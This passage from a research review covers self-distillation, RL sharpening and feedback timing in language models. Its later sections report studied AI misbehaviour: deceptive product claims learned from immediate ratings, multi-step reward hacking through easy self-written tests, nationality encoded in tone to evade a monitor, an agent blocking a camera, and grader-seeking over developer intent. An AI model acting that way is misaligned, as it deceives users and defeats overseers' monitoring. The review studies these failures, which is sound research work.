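The trained model is nearly three times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve B. Reinforcement learning could cause this because a group of eight attempts at B contains a success only about 15 per cent of the time. The other groups provide no training signal, while training on A keeps changing the parameters the model uses for both problems.

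Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, one base model could solve almost every problem that its trained version could.

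With so many attempts, a model could reach a right answer in mathematics by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning for the hardest school mathematics problems each model solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. Part of the narrowing came from a loss of variety in the answers, but the trained model still fell behind the base model when sampled at a higher temperature to restore that variety.

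Distillation from a stronger model did not have this effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. In this comparison, the larger model's reasoning gave the smaller one new information, whereas a pass-or-fail reward could only select from what the model already wrote.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of selection sharpening. The model shifts probability toward answers it already scores highly by some measure of its own, such as how likely it already is to give them. Fu and colleagues' method does this by squaring probabilities. Sharpening adds no new information, but it can still help because a model's best answers may be hard to find.

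Suppose a model starts its answer with "First" 60 per cent of the time and "Note" 40 per cent. After "First", it has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6 per cent. After "Note", it has only one continuation, so that answer has a probability of 40 per cent. A program that always picks the most likely next token starts with "First" and never finds the most likely answer. Training can include a search for that answer, so that the model later produces it directly.

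If self-improvement were only sharpening, it would make good answers more common without adding any that the model couldn't already produce. But what a model can produce depends on how many attempts it gets. A language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so it can in principle produce a solution that appears once in a million attempts, though that is too rare to rely on in practice. A method that made the solution appear once in ten attempts would be valuable, whether or not the ability counted as new.

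*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) presented a method that raises both pass@1 and pass@256. The method uses repeated attempts to find problems near or beyond the model's limit, gives guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. It worked on models from three families. This shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves. But the teacher's guidance adds outside information, so the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

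Results for self-distillation are mixed. In Ichihara and colleagues' tests on the 2025 AIME problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 37.4 to 40.4 per cent when the hidden information was the right solution, and to 40.7 per cent when it was the solution to another problem. But its pass@12, the share of problems solved at least once in 12 attempts, fell from 70.0 per cent to 65.0 and 63.3 per cent respectively. Pass@12 rose for their larger models, which answered in direct mode. The reversed training used by He and colleagues also raised pass@16 across seven tests, from 72.9 to 90.4 per cent for the largest model.

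These increases may not reflect new abilities, because the reversed students wrote far longer answers than the untrained model they were compared with, which ran in direct mode. The same untrained model solves many more problems in thinking mode, where it reasons at length. A fair test of new ability would therefore also need to sample the untrained model many times in thinking mode.

### Questions that repeated attempts did not solve

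The strongest evidence that later information can extend the range of problems a model solves comes from programming. Hübotter and colleagues selected questions that Qwen3-8B almost never answered correctly. On each of the nine hardest, the model had less than a 3 per cent chance of succeeding even once in 64 attempts. They then used SDPO to train the model on one question at a time, updating its parameters after every 16 attempts using feedback from the failed ones.

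They compared this with two alternatives that left the model's parameters unchanged. Repeated sampling drew independent attempts, while the multi-turn method added feedback from earlier attempts to the prompt. The table shows how often each method had found a solution within 2,750 attempts.

| Method | Nine very hard questions | Nineteen hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 53.2% | 78% |
| Repeated sampling | 41.5% | 72.3% |
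| Multi-turn | 35.6% | 68.4% |

On the very hard questions, SDPO also reached a 22 per cent chance of success with about a third as many attempts as the other two methods. It solved every question that either of them solved. It also solved one that neither did, first succeeding on attempt 321, after 20 updates.

The self-teacher's judgements of individual tokens were good enough to guide the student to a solution, even though the self-teacher could rarely produce one itself. Before training, when it wrote its own answer after reading one round of feedback, its success rate was below 1 per cent on almost every question and zero on 78 per cent of them.

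This is possible because a teacher can help fix one mistake even if it can't fix them all. Suppose a correct program has to avoid three separate mistakes, and the model avoids each one 5 per cent of the time. It then succeeds once in 8,000 attempts. If an error message reveals the first mistake and the self-teacher always corrects it, the self-teacher still succeeds only once in 400 attempts, so it looks useless when judged by its finished programs. But a student that learns this correction improves from one success in 8,000 attempts to one in 400. After learning the second correction, it succeeds once in 20.

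A pass-or-fail reward can't help in this way, because until an attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing and GRPO amounts to repeated sampling. Tan and Hong's method has the same limit, because its teacher needs to read a correct attempt. Error messages can guide training before the first success, because they point to different corrections for different failures even when every score is zero.

The multi-turn method also had this feedback and still did worse than repeated sampling. One possible reason is that its prompt had limited space, so the software had to discard the oldest messages after roughly a thousand attempts. SDPO instead kept what it had learned in the model's parameters.

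However, the evidence comes from only nine questions. Each counts for 11 percentage points, so SDPO's lead over repeated sampling amounts to about one question. The researchers also left out questions that no method had solved, which raises the percentages. The base model may have been able to solve the question that only SDPO solved, but too rarely for the experiment to show. A model with a 1 in 2,000 chance of success on each attempt would fail 2,750 times in a row about a quarter of the time.

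### An experiment that would separate the explanations

SDPO may have succeeded on these questions because the error messages taught the model what was wrong with its programs, or because repeated training changed how it searched, perhaps by making it reason longer or try more varied approaches. Hübotter and colleagues' main experiments give some support to the first explanation, since students did better when the teacher's input included error messages as well as successful attempts. But those experiments compared error messages with no messages, and the studies in mathematics show that irrelevant text can also change what a student learns.

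A better test would run SDPO on several hundred very hard questions under four conditions: with the real error message, with an error message from a program for another question, with only the word "failed", and with no feedback. Every condition would have the same number of attempts, the same limit on answer length and no ceiling on the loss. The researchers would also sample the model before SDPO training tens of thousands of times on each question, in both direct and thinking modes, to estimate how often it already succeeds.

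If the model learns something new from the messages, the real ones should lead to many more solutions than the borrowed ones, especially on questions that the untrained model never solves. If training only brings out an ability the model already has, the borrowed messages should work about as well, and most of the solutions should be to questions that the untrained model sometimes solves in thinking mode. Some of the questions could depend on a software library written for the experiment, whose rules appear only in its error messages. The untrained model could only guess those rules, so a large advantage for the real messages on these questions would be hard to explain as the sharpening of an existing ability.

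## Whether seeing the answer spoils the reasoning

A model that isn't given the answer to a problem has to search for it, and may try a method, reach a contradiction and start again. If the answer is in its prompt, it only has to write reasoning that leads there. Rationalisation trains the student on reasoning written this way, and self-distillation trains it to match a teacher that no longer needs to search. The student may therefore learn to leave out the expressions of doubt and the checks that it needs when it works without the answer.

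### Rationales that only assert the answer

Some of STaR's rationales already had this fault. Zelikman and colleagues collected examples from CommonsenseQA that end in the right answer without giving a reason for it. One question is about what small thing a singer had after his foot caught on a wire. The rationale starts from the premise that the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble, and ends with the answer "stumble". Another is about where people can gain knowledge other than from school or text. Its rationale repeats the question and then gives the answer "meeting".

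In some experiments, the training texts included questions with hints, so that the model would keep its ability to work from a hint. The model apparently learned that the hinted option was always right. When asked where Billy might have been while waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it argued that people wait for flights at an airport, then answered "train station", the hinted option.

Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The rationale about Billy is clearly unfaithful, but STaR's filter would keep it because the filter checks only the final answer.

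The filter is weakest when a question has few options, as Zelikman and colleagues warn. Suppose a model reasons its way to the right answer on 40 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 60, inventing a rationale each time. With two options, 30 of the guesses are right, so 30 of the 70 rationales that pass the filter (43 per cent) are invented. With five options, 12 of 52 are invented (23 per cent). Hints could make this worse. If the model then justifies the hinted option on every question it got wrong, all 100 rationales pass, and as many as 60 may be invented.

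These experiments don't show how far rationalisation makes stated reasoning less faithful. Zelikman and colleagues describe the faults without counting them. Their raters preferred the trained model's rationales to the untrained model's, but the raters were judging how well each rationale justified the answer, and an invented justification can be convincing. The trained model in that test also hadn't been given hints during training. A direct test would be to alter the rationale and check whether the answer changes. If the answer changed less often after training with hints than without them, the hints would have made the reasoning less faithful.

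The effect on accuracy is easier to measure. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons at length solve mathematics problems, with and without a full solution in the prompt. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct responses written with the solution and another copy on 800 written without it. The table gives accuracy on four tests.

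| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Responses written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Responses written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Every response in both sets was correct, so a filter on final answers could not have prevented this. The second set is close to what STaR's rationalisation produces, except that the hint was a full solution. Responses in that set averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for those written without help. STaR's hint had helped a much weaker model, which wrote rationales of only a few sentences and so had no long reasoning to lose.

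### The average of many informed teachers

In most forms of self-distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, but those probabilities still depend on a fact hidden from the student. When the student cannot infer this fact from the request, this limits what it can learn.

Take one position in the text. Let f be the hidden fact, P(f) its probability given the request and the text so far, and q_f(v) the probability that a teacher who knows f gives to the next token v. The student must use the same probabilities p(v) whatever f is. With the teacher first in the KL divergence, training minimises

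Σ_f P(f) · KL(q_f ‖ p) = constant − Σ_v [ Σ_f P(f) · q_f(v) ] · log p(v)

The constant does not depend on the student. The expression in square brackets is the average of the teachers' probabilities, and the whole sum is smallest when p(v) equals that average. With the student first, training instead minimises

Σ_f P(f) · KL(p ‖ q_f) = Σ_v p(v) · [ log p(v) − Σ_f P(f) · log q_f(v) ]

This is smallest when log p(v) equals the average of the teachers' logarithms plus a constant. The student then matches the teachers' geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

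p(v) ∝ Π_f q_f(v)^P(f)

Suppose 80 per cent of the people who ask for the numbers from 1 to n want n included, and a teacher who knows which version each user wants gives it a probability of 0.9. With the teacher first, the student's probability of including n becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. With the student first, the two products are 0.9^0.8 × 0.1^0.2 = 0.58 for including n and 0.1^0.8 × 0.9^0.2 = 0.155 for leaving it out. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a probability of 0.79 for including n.

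The student therefore includes n 74 or 79 per cent of the time, regardless of who is asking. This satisfies 64 or 67 per cent of users, while always including n would satisfy 80 per cent. So a student that matches well-informed teachers can do worse than one that ignores them. An outcome reward for satisfying the user would favour always including n.

In this example, longer training cannot bring the average divergence below 0.25 with the teacher first or 0.31 with the student first. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for the teacher-first case. The loss is the student's distance from the average teacher plus the mutual information between the next token and the hidden fact, which measures how much knowing the fact changes the teacher's choice of token. Training the student cannot reduce the mutual information, so the loss cannot fall below it.

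The limit disappears when the student could have worked out the fact. If the request says "up to but not including n", every informed teacher favours the same code, and the student can match them all. Similarly, 17 × 23 is always 391. But Yang and colleagues argue that the limit still applies to worked solutions in mathematics, because a problem usually has several valid solutions. Even if the student learns the answer, it cannot predict which solution the teacher read and will therefore favour.

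*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a student learns nothing from a perfect teacher. The task is to write a string of identical binary digits. With ten digits, a student that picks at random succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher is given the student's finished attempt and repeats its last digit in every position, so it always succeeds. But the student has to choose each digit before the last one is available. The teacher's digit is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, which matches the 50 per cent probability that the student already gives each, so teacher-first training changes nothing.

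### Appeals to an invisible solution

Even after the student reaches the average, individual examples keep pulling it up or down. At 0.74, each user who wants n included pulls the student up towards 0.9, a distance of 0.16, while each of the others pulls it down towards 0.1, a distance of 0.64. The first group has four times as many users, so the pulls cancel on average. Yang and colleagues argue that they don't fully cancel in practice, because each update changes the starting point for the next. They also argue that the model gradually learns to associate particular requests with their hidden solutions.

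This is possible, but ordinary fine-tuning also pulls a model in conflicting directions, and developers can limit the damage with smaller updates and more varied data. The proof establishes that a gap remains, but experiments are needed to determine whether it harms the model.

Yang and colleagues did observe harm from self-distillation. One trained model, given only a problem, wrote that "the reference solution" used nine values. It later wrote that the reference solution's answer was "No", which contradicted its own calculation, and began to re-examine its work. References to an unseen solution became more common throughout 100 steps of training, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The researchers also tried training on only one token at each position. The references were most common with the teacher's top-ranked token and least common with the student's,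 but they increased in both cases.

Students in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) also wrote phrases such as "the given solution" when they had only the question. Shenfeld and colleagues had seen a milder form of this fault in students that opened with "Based on the text..." when they had no text. Such an opening does little harm, but a model that defers to a solution it cannot see may abandon correct work.

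The effect on final accuracy varies. Yang and colleagues' self-distilled model, trained with worked solutions, still rose from an average of 51.5 per cent to 52.5 per cent on five tests of reasoning about images. But in *CEPO* (2026), models self-distilled with either Zhao and colleagues' method or SDPO scored below the untrained model on four of five tests.

A teacher can also be biased towards the solution it has read. If the reference solves a geometry problem with coordinates and the student starts with similar triangles, the teacher may give the student's next step a low probability even if it is correct. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Harne and others that describes this bias. In their own measurements, a teacher that had read the full record of the reasoning favoured correct answers over incorrect ones on average when the attempts were short, but favoured incorrect ones when the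 attempts were long.

The teacher showed a similar bias when Hübotter and colleagues put the student's own attempt in the teacher's prompt. The average entropy of the student's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, fell from 0.38 to 0.23, so the student explored fewer alternatives.

### Losses in models that reason at length

The clearest evidence of harm comes from thinking models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five of these models on 15,000 mathematics problems, using a self-teacher that read the full solution. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

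| Thinking model | Before | After | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 37.2 | 30.8 | 17% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 59.1 | 53.4 | 10% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 63.5 | 57.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, later version | 72.0 | 68.3 | 5% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 61.2 | 60.4 | 1% |

For OLMo, the 95 per cent interval includes no loss at all. For the four Qwen models it does not.

A control experiment suggests that giving the teacher the hidden solution is one cause of the decline. When an 8-billion-parameter teacher scored the smallest model's attempts without the solution, the student's average rose from 37.2 to 39.2 per cent. When the same teacher had the solution, the average fell from 37.2 to 35.0 per cent. Training attempts stopped at 4,096 tokens, while the tests allowed 38,912, which might have taught the model to neglect long reasoning. But both students had the same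 training limit, so it cannot fully explain the decline.

The losses appeared only when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the self-distilled models did as well as the originals or better, but with 32,000 or more, they did no better and often worse. The informed teacher could write short solutions because it had the answer, whereas the student became briefer without having it.

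Kaur and colleagues suggest that the hidden solution suppresses reconsideration. They call a position a fork if the teacher's most likely next token has a probability below 25 per cent, which leaves several continuations open. In a thinking model's attempts, showing the teacher the full solution reduced the typical share of forks from about 8.3 to 3.5 per cent of positions. In attempts by a model that does not think at length, the share stayed near 6 per cent. The informed teacher also gave low probability to words that introduce second thoughts, even when they were useful. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the student gave the word "but" about 330,000 times the probability that the teacher gave it.

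Kim and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar cause. They counted ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", in responses to 100 problems. Responses written without help averaged 13,054 tokens and contained 182.5 of these words on average. With the full solution in the prompt, responses averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 of these words, so their rate fell from about 14 per thousand tokens to 5. When they trained the same model with SDPO on mathematics, using full solutions, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell by about 40 per cent in relative terms, whereas GRPO raised it slightly.

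He and colleagues' reversed training fits this account, since students that moved away from an informed teacher hesitated more and scored higher.

### Testing the role of doubt

Losing expressions of doubt can lower accuracy. During ordinary GRPO training, Kim and colleagues gave every doubt word an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in correct attempts. Answers became shorter and less accurate, though the damage was smaller than with SDPO. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned each of four models on 800 of the model's own reasoning records, written with expressions of doubt suppressed. Afterwards, each model solved two to six fewer of the 30 AIME 2024 problems.

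It is less clear that losing these second thoughts explains the harm from self-distillation. Zhang and colleagues tried to protect them by removing or reducing the training loss wherever the student had written a word such as "wait", "but" or "check". The student's use of these words changed by about 1 per cent or less, and accuracy did not improve. But they ran this test on short, direct attempts, where self-distillation was already raising accuracy, so there was no harm to undo.

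The suppression account has more trouble explaining another of their findings. The informed teacher lowered the probability of these words in both short and long attempts, yet only training on long attempts did harm. Qwen3-1.7B improved after 50 steps with short attempts, whichever of the three kinds of reference was used, but with long attempts in thinking mode it did worse than the untrained model with all three. SmolLM3 showed the same reversal with the full record of the reasoning. Kaur and colleagues likewise found that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 kept its accuracy (59.0 per cent compared with 59.1) when they turned thinking off during training and back on for the tests.

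Switching from short to long attempts changes the student's reasoning mode and the share of the attempt that the loss covers, as well as the length. The loss covers only the first 1,024 tokens, which is all of a short attempt but just the opening of a long one. When Zhang and colleagues extended the loss to 4,096 tokens, or spread it over the whole attempt, accuracy seemed to rise by about four points. However, those runs had stopped at step 25 and the original at step 50. At the same step, the advantage was less than one point, so most of the apparent gain came from stopping before training lowered accuracy further.

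Kaur and colleagues' word counts allow a simpler explanation. The students may mainly have been stopping too soon, while expressing roughly the usual amount of doubt up to that point. After self-distillation, the average response was 21 per cent shorter. Relative to length, words for checking became 17 per cent rarer, but words for hedging and backtracking became only 2 to 5 per cent rarer. Kaur and colleagues say they have not established the cause. To separate the explanations, researchers could protect the doubt words during training on long attempts, where the damage occurs, and compare students whose answers are equally long.

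### Confidence after training on successes

Expressing less doubt would be harmless if the model could still estimate how likely it was to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPICAR* that STaR damages calibration because it trains only on correct attempts, so the model never learns to recognise incorrect ones. They measured confidence by asking each model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no".

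Their remedy keeps the failed attempts. The model still learns to solve problems only from the successful attempts, but it also learns to judge both kinds, answering "yes" for right ones and "no" for wrong ones. The table gives the calibration error on mathematics problems. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into bands by confidence, so lower is better.

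| Model | Before training | STaR | With self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

STaR greatly increased the error in only one of the six models and slightly reduced it in the largest Qwen model, so the harm is not general. Self-evaluation beat STaR in the four larger models but made the two smallest worse. The results also provide little evidence about the effect of seeing the answer, because Yeom and colleagues describe STaR as a filter that keeps correct attempts, and they attribute the harm to the filter rather than the hint.

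### Shorter answers as an improvement

Proponents of self-distillation see brevity as a benefit. SDPO's answers to science and tool-use questions were much shorter than GRPO's and on average more accurate. In chemistry, one model's answers were 11 times shorter and still more accurate. Hübotter and colleagues attribute much of GRPO's extra length to filler and circular reasoning. In one example, the models had to choose from four options for how a molecule divides between oil and water. The GRPO model's long reasoning was useless: it wrote 5,549 tokens, used "Wait" 25 times, wrote that it was going in circles, and chose the wrong option. The SDPO model chose the right one in 764 tokens, but it did so by calling that option a reasonable estimate for a molecule of this kind, so the example doesn't show that its shorter reasoning was sound.

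Kim and colleagues attribute the conflict with their own results to how closely the test resembles the training. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test questions are of the same types. In the programming experiment, the model was trained and tested on the same 131 problems. Their own mathematics set has about 14,000 varied problems, and the tests came from elsewhere. A model that has practised one type of calculation hundreds of times can safely stop rechecking it, but an unfamiliar problem needs more checking.

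They tested this by changing the number of training problems. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On new competition problems, it did worse than the untrained model, even when trained on the full set. In these experiments, shorter answers therefore seem to help only when the tasks are familiar.

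Developers can also change how the teacher's signal enters training. Zhao and colleagues put a ceiling on the loss, though He and colleagues found that a very low ceiling can reverse the training. According to Kaur and colleagues, a more recent version of Zhao and colleagues' method ignores the teacher's signal on words of deliberation. That choice suggests these words are more than filler. *DemoPSD* (2026) lists other methods that use the teacher only on certain requests, or weight its signal according to how uncertain it is.

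Another option is to give the teacher less information. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, short hints worked better than full solutions for the larger models. Kaur and colleagues found that a teacher given only the final answer did less harm than one given the whole solution, and its students' responses stayed closer to their original length. They also point to Composer 2.5, a coding model from the company Cursor, whose training puts short hints in the teacher's prompt. But Zhang and colleagues' students lost accuracy on long attempts even when the teacher was given only the final answer.

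*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares 16 kinds of hidden information on three tests for agents. It suggests choosing information that makes the teacher disagree with the student mainly at the steps where the student went wrong. This was a better guide to how much the student would learn than the teacher's own improvement, which was unreliable. Combining strong information with GRPO worked better than GRPO alone, but fixed information could become redundant and encourage overfitting on small datasets.

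Yang and colleagues use an outcome reward to set the direction of every update and the teacher only to adjust its size. Their method starts from GRPO's advantage. In a successful attempt, tokens get more credit if the teacher gives them a higher probability than the student does. In a failed one, tokens get more blame if the teacher gives them a lower probability. Suppose a failed attempt at the numbers function has an advantage of −1, and the student gave the plus sign a probability of 0.9 where the informed teacher gives it 0.1. The ratio is 9, but the method caps it at 1.2, so the plus sign gets −1.2, while tokens with the same probability under both models keep −1.

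At the start of training, the method applies only half of this adjustment, so the plus sign gets −1.1, and the adjustment falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. Even so, the model averaged 56.2 per cent on the five image tests, compared with 53.9 for GRPO and 52.9 for a simple sum of GRPO's loss and the self-distillation loss. Such a large gain from a small, brief adjustment needs to be replicated. The method also lacks one of SDPO's main advantages, because, as with GRPO, the model learns nothing when every attempt fails.

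Researchers still disagree about what causes the harm. Yang and colleagues argue that leakage follows whenever hidden information affects the direction of an update, whatever its form. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, attributes the harm to the kind of information used rather than to self-distillation itself, and notes that the same information can harm thinking models but help others. Choosing shorter or vaguer information may well preserve a model's tendency to check its work, but it does not solve the averaging problem.

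## Whether feedback given after the consequences makes models more honest

Developers usually ask people to rate an answer as soon as they have read it, when good and bad advice can look alike. A shopper may give the top rating to an assistant that recommends a television, then discover at home that the screen lacks the resolution the assistant promised. A model trained on such ratings can learn to make false promises because they get high ratings.

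In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that people should rate answers after seeing the consequences. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) warn that rewarding consequences can teach a model plans that its overseers do not understand.

### What the user expects and what the user gets

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. Let z be the user's state of mind afterwards, s a possible state of the world (such as whether the television has an 8K screen), and U(s, z) how well things turn out for a user who acts on z when the world is in state s. Then

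foresight value = Σ_s b(s | z) · U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ_s P(s) · U(s, z)

Here b is what the user believes after the conversation, and P comes from a simulator that is not given the conversation. What the assistant writes affects U in both formulas, because it influences what the user buys, but it affects the estimate of what the product is like only in the foresight value.

Suppose the television has no 8K screen. Buying a television is worth 1 to the user if it has an 8K screen and −1 if it does not, and buying nothing is worth 0. A false claim makes the user 95 per cent sure that the television has an 8K screen, so the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9. After an honest answer, the user buys nothing and the value is 0, so the lie gets the higher immediate rating.

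Suppose a simulator supplies the outcome, and wrongly gives the television a 10 per cent chance of having the screen. The hindsight value of the lie is then 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8, so the honest answer scores higher. Even a poor simulator is good enough here, because the lie has a positive value only if the simulator puts the chance above 50 per cent. But if the simulator had access to the assistant's claim, and this raised its estimate to 80 per cent, the value of the lie would rise to 0.6, so the model's answer must be kept out of the simulator's input.

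Some consequences take a long time to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the measured difference between two policies by at most γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ), where R is the range of possible rewards per step and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50.

### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

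Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. The tests covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each conversation, the assistant could see the price and eight features of three options, while the customer had to ask about the features. Some entries were unspecified, so an honest assistant sometimes had to admit that it didn't know.

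A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. The training data contained 10,000 of these conversation pairs for each setting. The assistants were Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained with PPO or DPO.

The researchers also calculated a true utility for each customer. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,600 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 gets 0.63. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter shopping assistant trained with PPO, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

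| When the rater judged the conversation | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. The lowest score for a purchase is −1, so a utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers bought something that lacked what they needed. In one conversation, an assistant trained with immediate feedback claimed that two of three televisions had 8K screens, when none did. An assistant trained with hindsight told the customer that none did. For the restaurant and course assistants too, immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

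The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants, both with 8 billion parameters and trained with DPO.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. This supports the central claim that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in the quality of advice. However, the researchers assigned the requirements and scripted the assistants' replies, and the purchases were imaginary.

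Customers who bought nothing also received no further information, so anyone the assistant talked out of a good purchase never found out. Training with this limited hindsight could make an assistant too discouraging. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because an average utility of 0.43 is possible only if at least 43 per cent of customers bought something suitable.

Training only on shopping conversations also changed the models' scores on general honesty tests. Hindsight training improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common falsehoods. On the TrustLLM benchmark's tests for invented information, the original 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.44, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.43 and the one trained with hindsight 0.50.

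Other gains were much smaller. On HaluEval, another test for invented information, the model's question-answering score was 0.57 before training, 0.50 after training on immediate ratings and 0.58 after training on hindsight feedback. TrustLLM also tests for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, by measuring how much answers shift with a user's stated preferences. Those scores, where lower is better, were 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667 in the same order. So hindsight feedback mostly prevented the damage that immediate ratings caused, and only sometimes made the model clearly more honest than before training.

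### Rewards that reach back to earlier steps

Farquhar and colleagues study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers would not want. Sometimes one action is enough, as when a flattering answer gets a good rating. In multi-step reward hacking, an early action sets up a later one, and neither would earn the full reward alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that follow:

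ordinary training: maximise r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA: maximise r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The second line is their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Here r is the immediate reward for action a in situation s. The approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later, made before the outcome is known. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

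In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether each was valid and correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. Suppose thorough and easy tests both earn 1, and the code then earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1 on easy ones. Ordinary training favours easy tests because they lead to a total of 2, compared with 1.6 for thorough tests. Under MONA, the code's reward cannot influence the choice of tests, so both kinds earn 1.

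The ordinary model learned to write easy tests and then poor code that passed them. The MONA model received less reward during training but wrote better code, as measured by separate, high-quality tests.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

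The model from ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than is possible without information about nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh teacher and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without that information, and the same change did not affect its performance.

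The third environment was a simple grid where an agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, and the task ended when a camera detected this. An agent that optimised reward over enough steps blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole, but the MONA agent did not.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depended on outcomes. A frozen copy of the model read the rewritten loan application and made the decision, and the result determined the approval for the rewriting. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone. They cite this as a failure of hindsight feedback and argue that foresight is safer for future superhuman models.

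The setup resembles RLHS, since someone acts on the model's text and the facts then determine the score. The score correctly measured whether the decision matched the data, but it omitted the rule against using nationality, and the monitor meant to enforce that rule could not detect the signal. A shopping score that included only the price and the screen would likewise leave an assistant free to break rules it did not cover.

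MONA also has drawbacks. A model trained this way will probably not discover good plans that its overseers cannot foresee. The researchers give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. In 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of that time. They also acknowledge that it cannot fix sycophancy, because a model can win approval through flattery in a single step.

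### Honest when honesty is scored

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes models attend to the grader more than to their developers. This is hard to observe directly, because a model that follows the grader's preferences behaves the same way as one that follows its developers' intentions when the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

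The researchers therefore created a conflict between the two. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows how much the model follows the grader.

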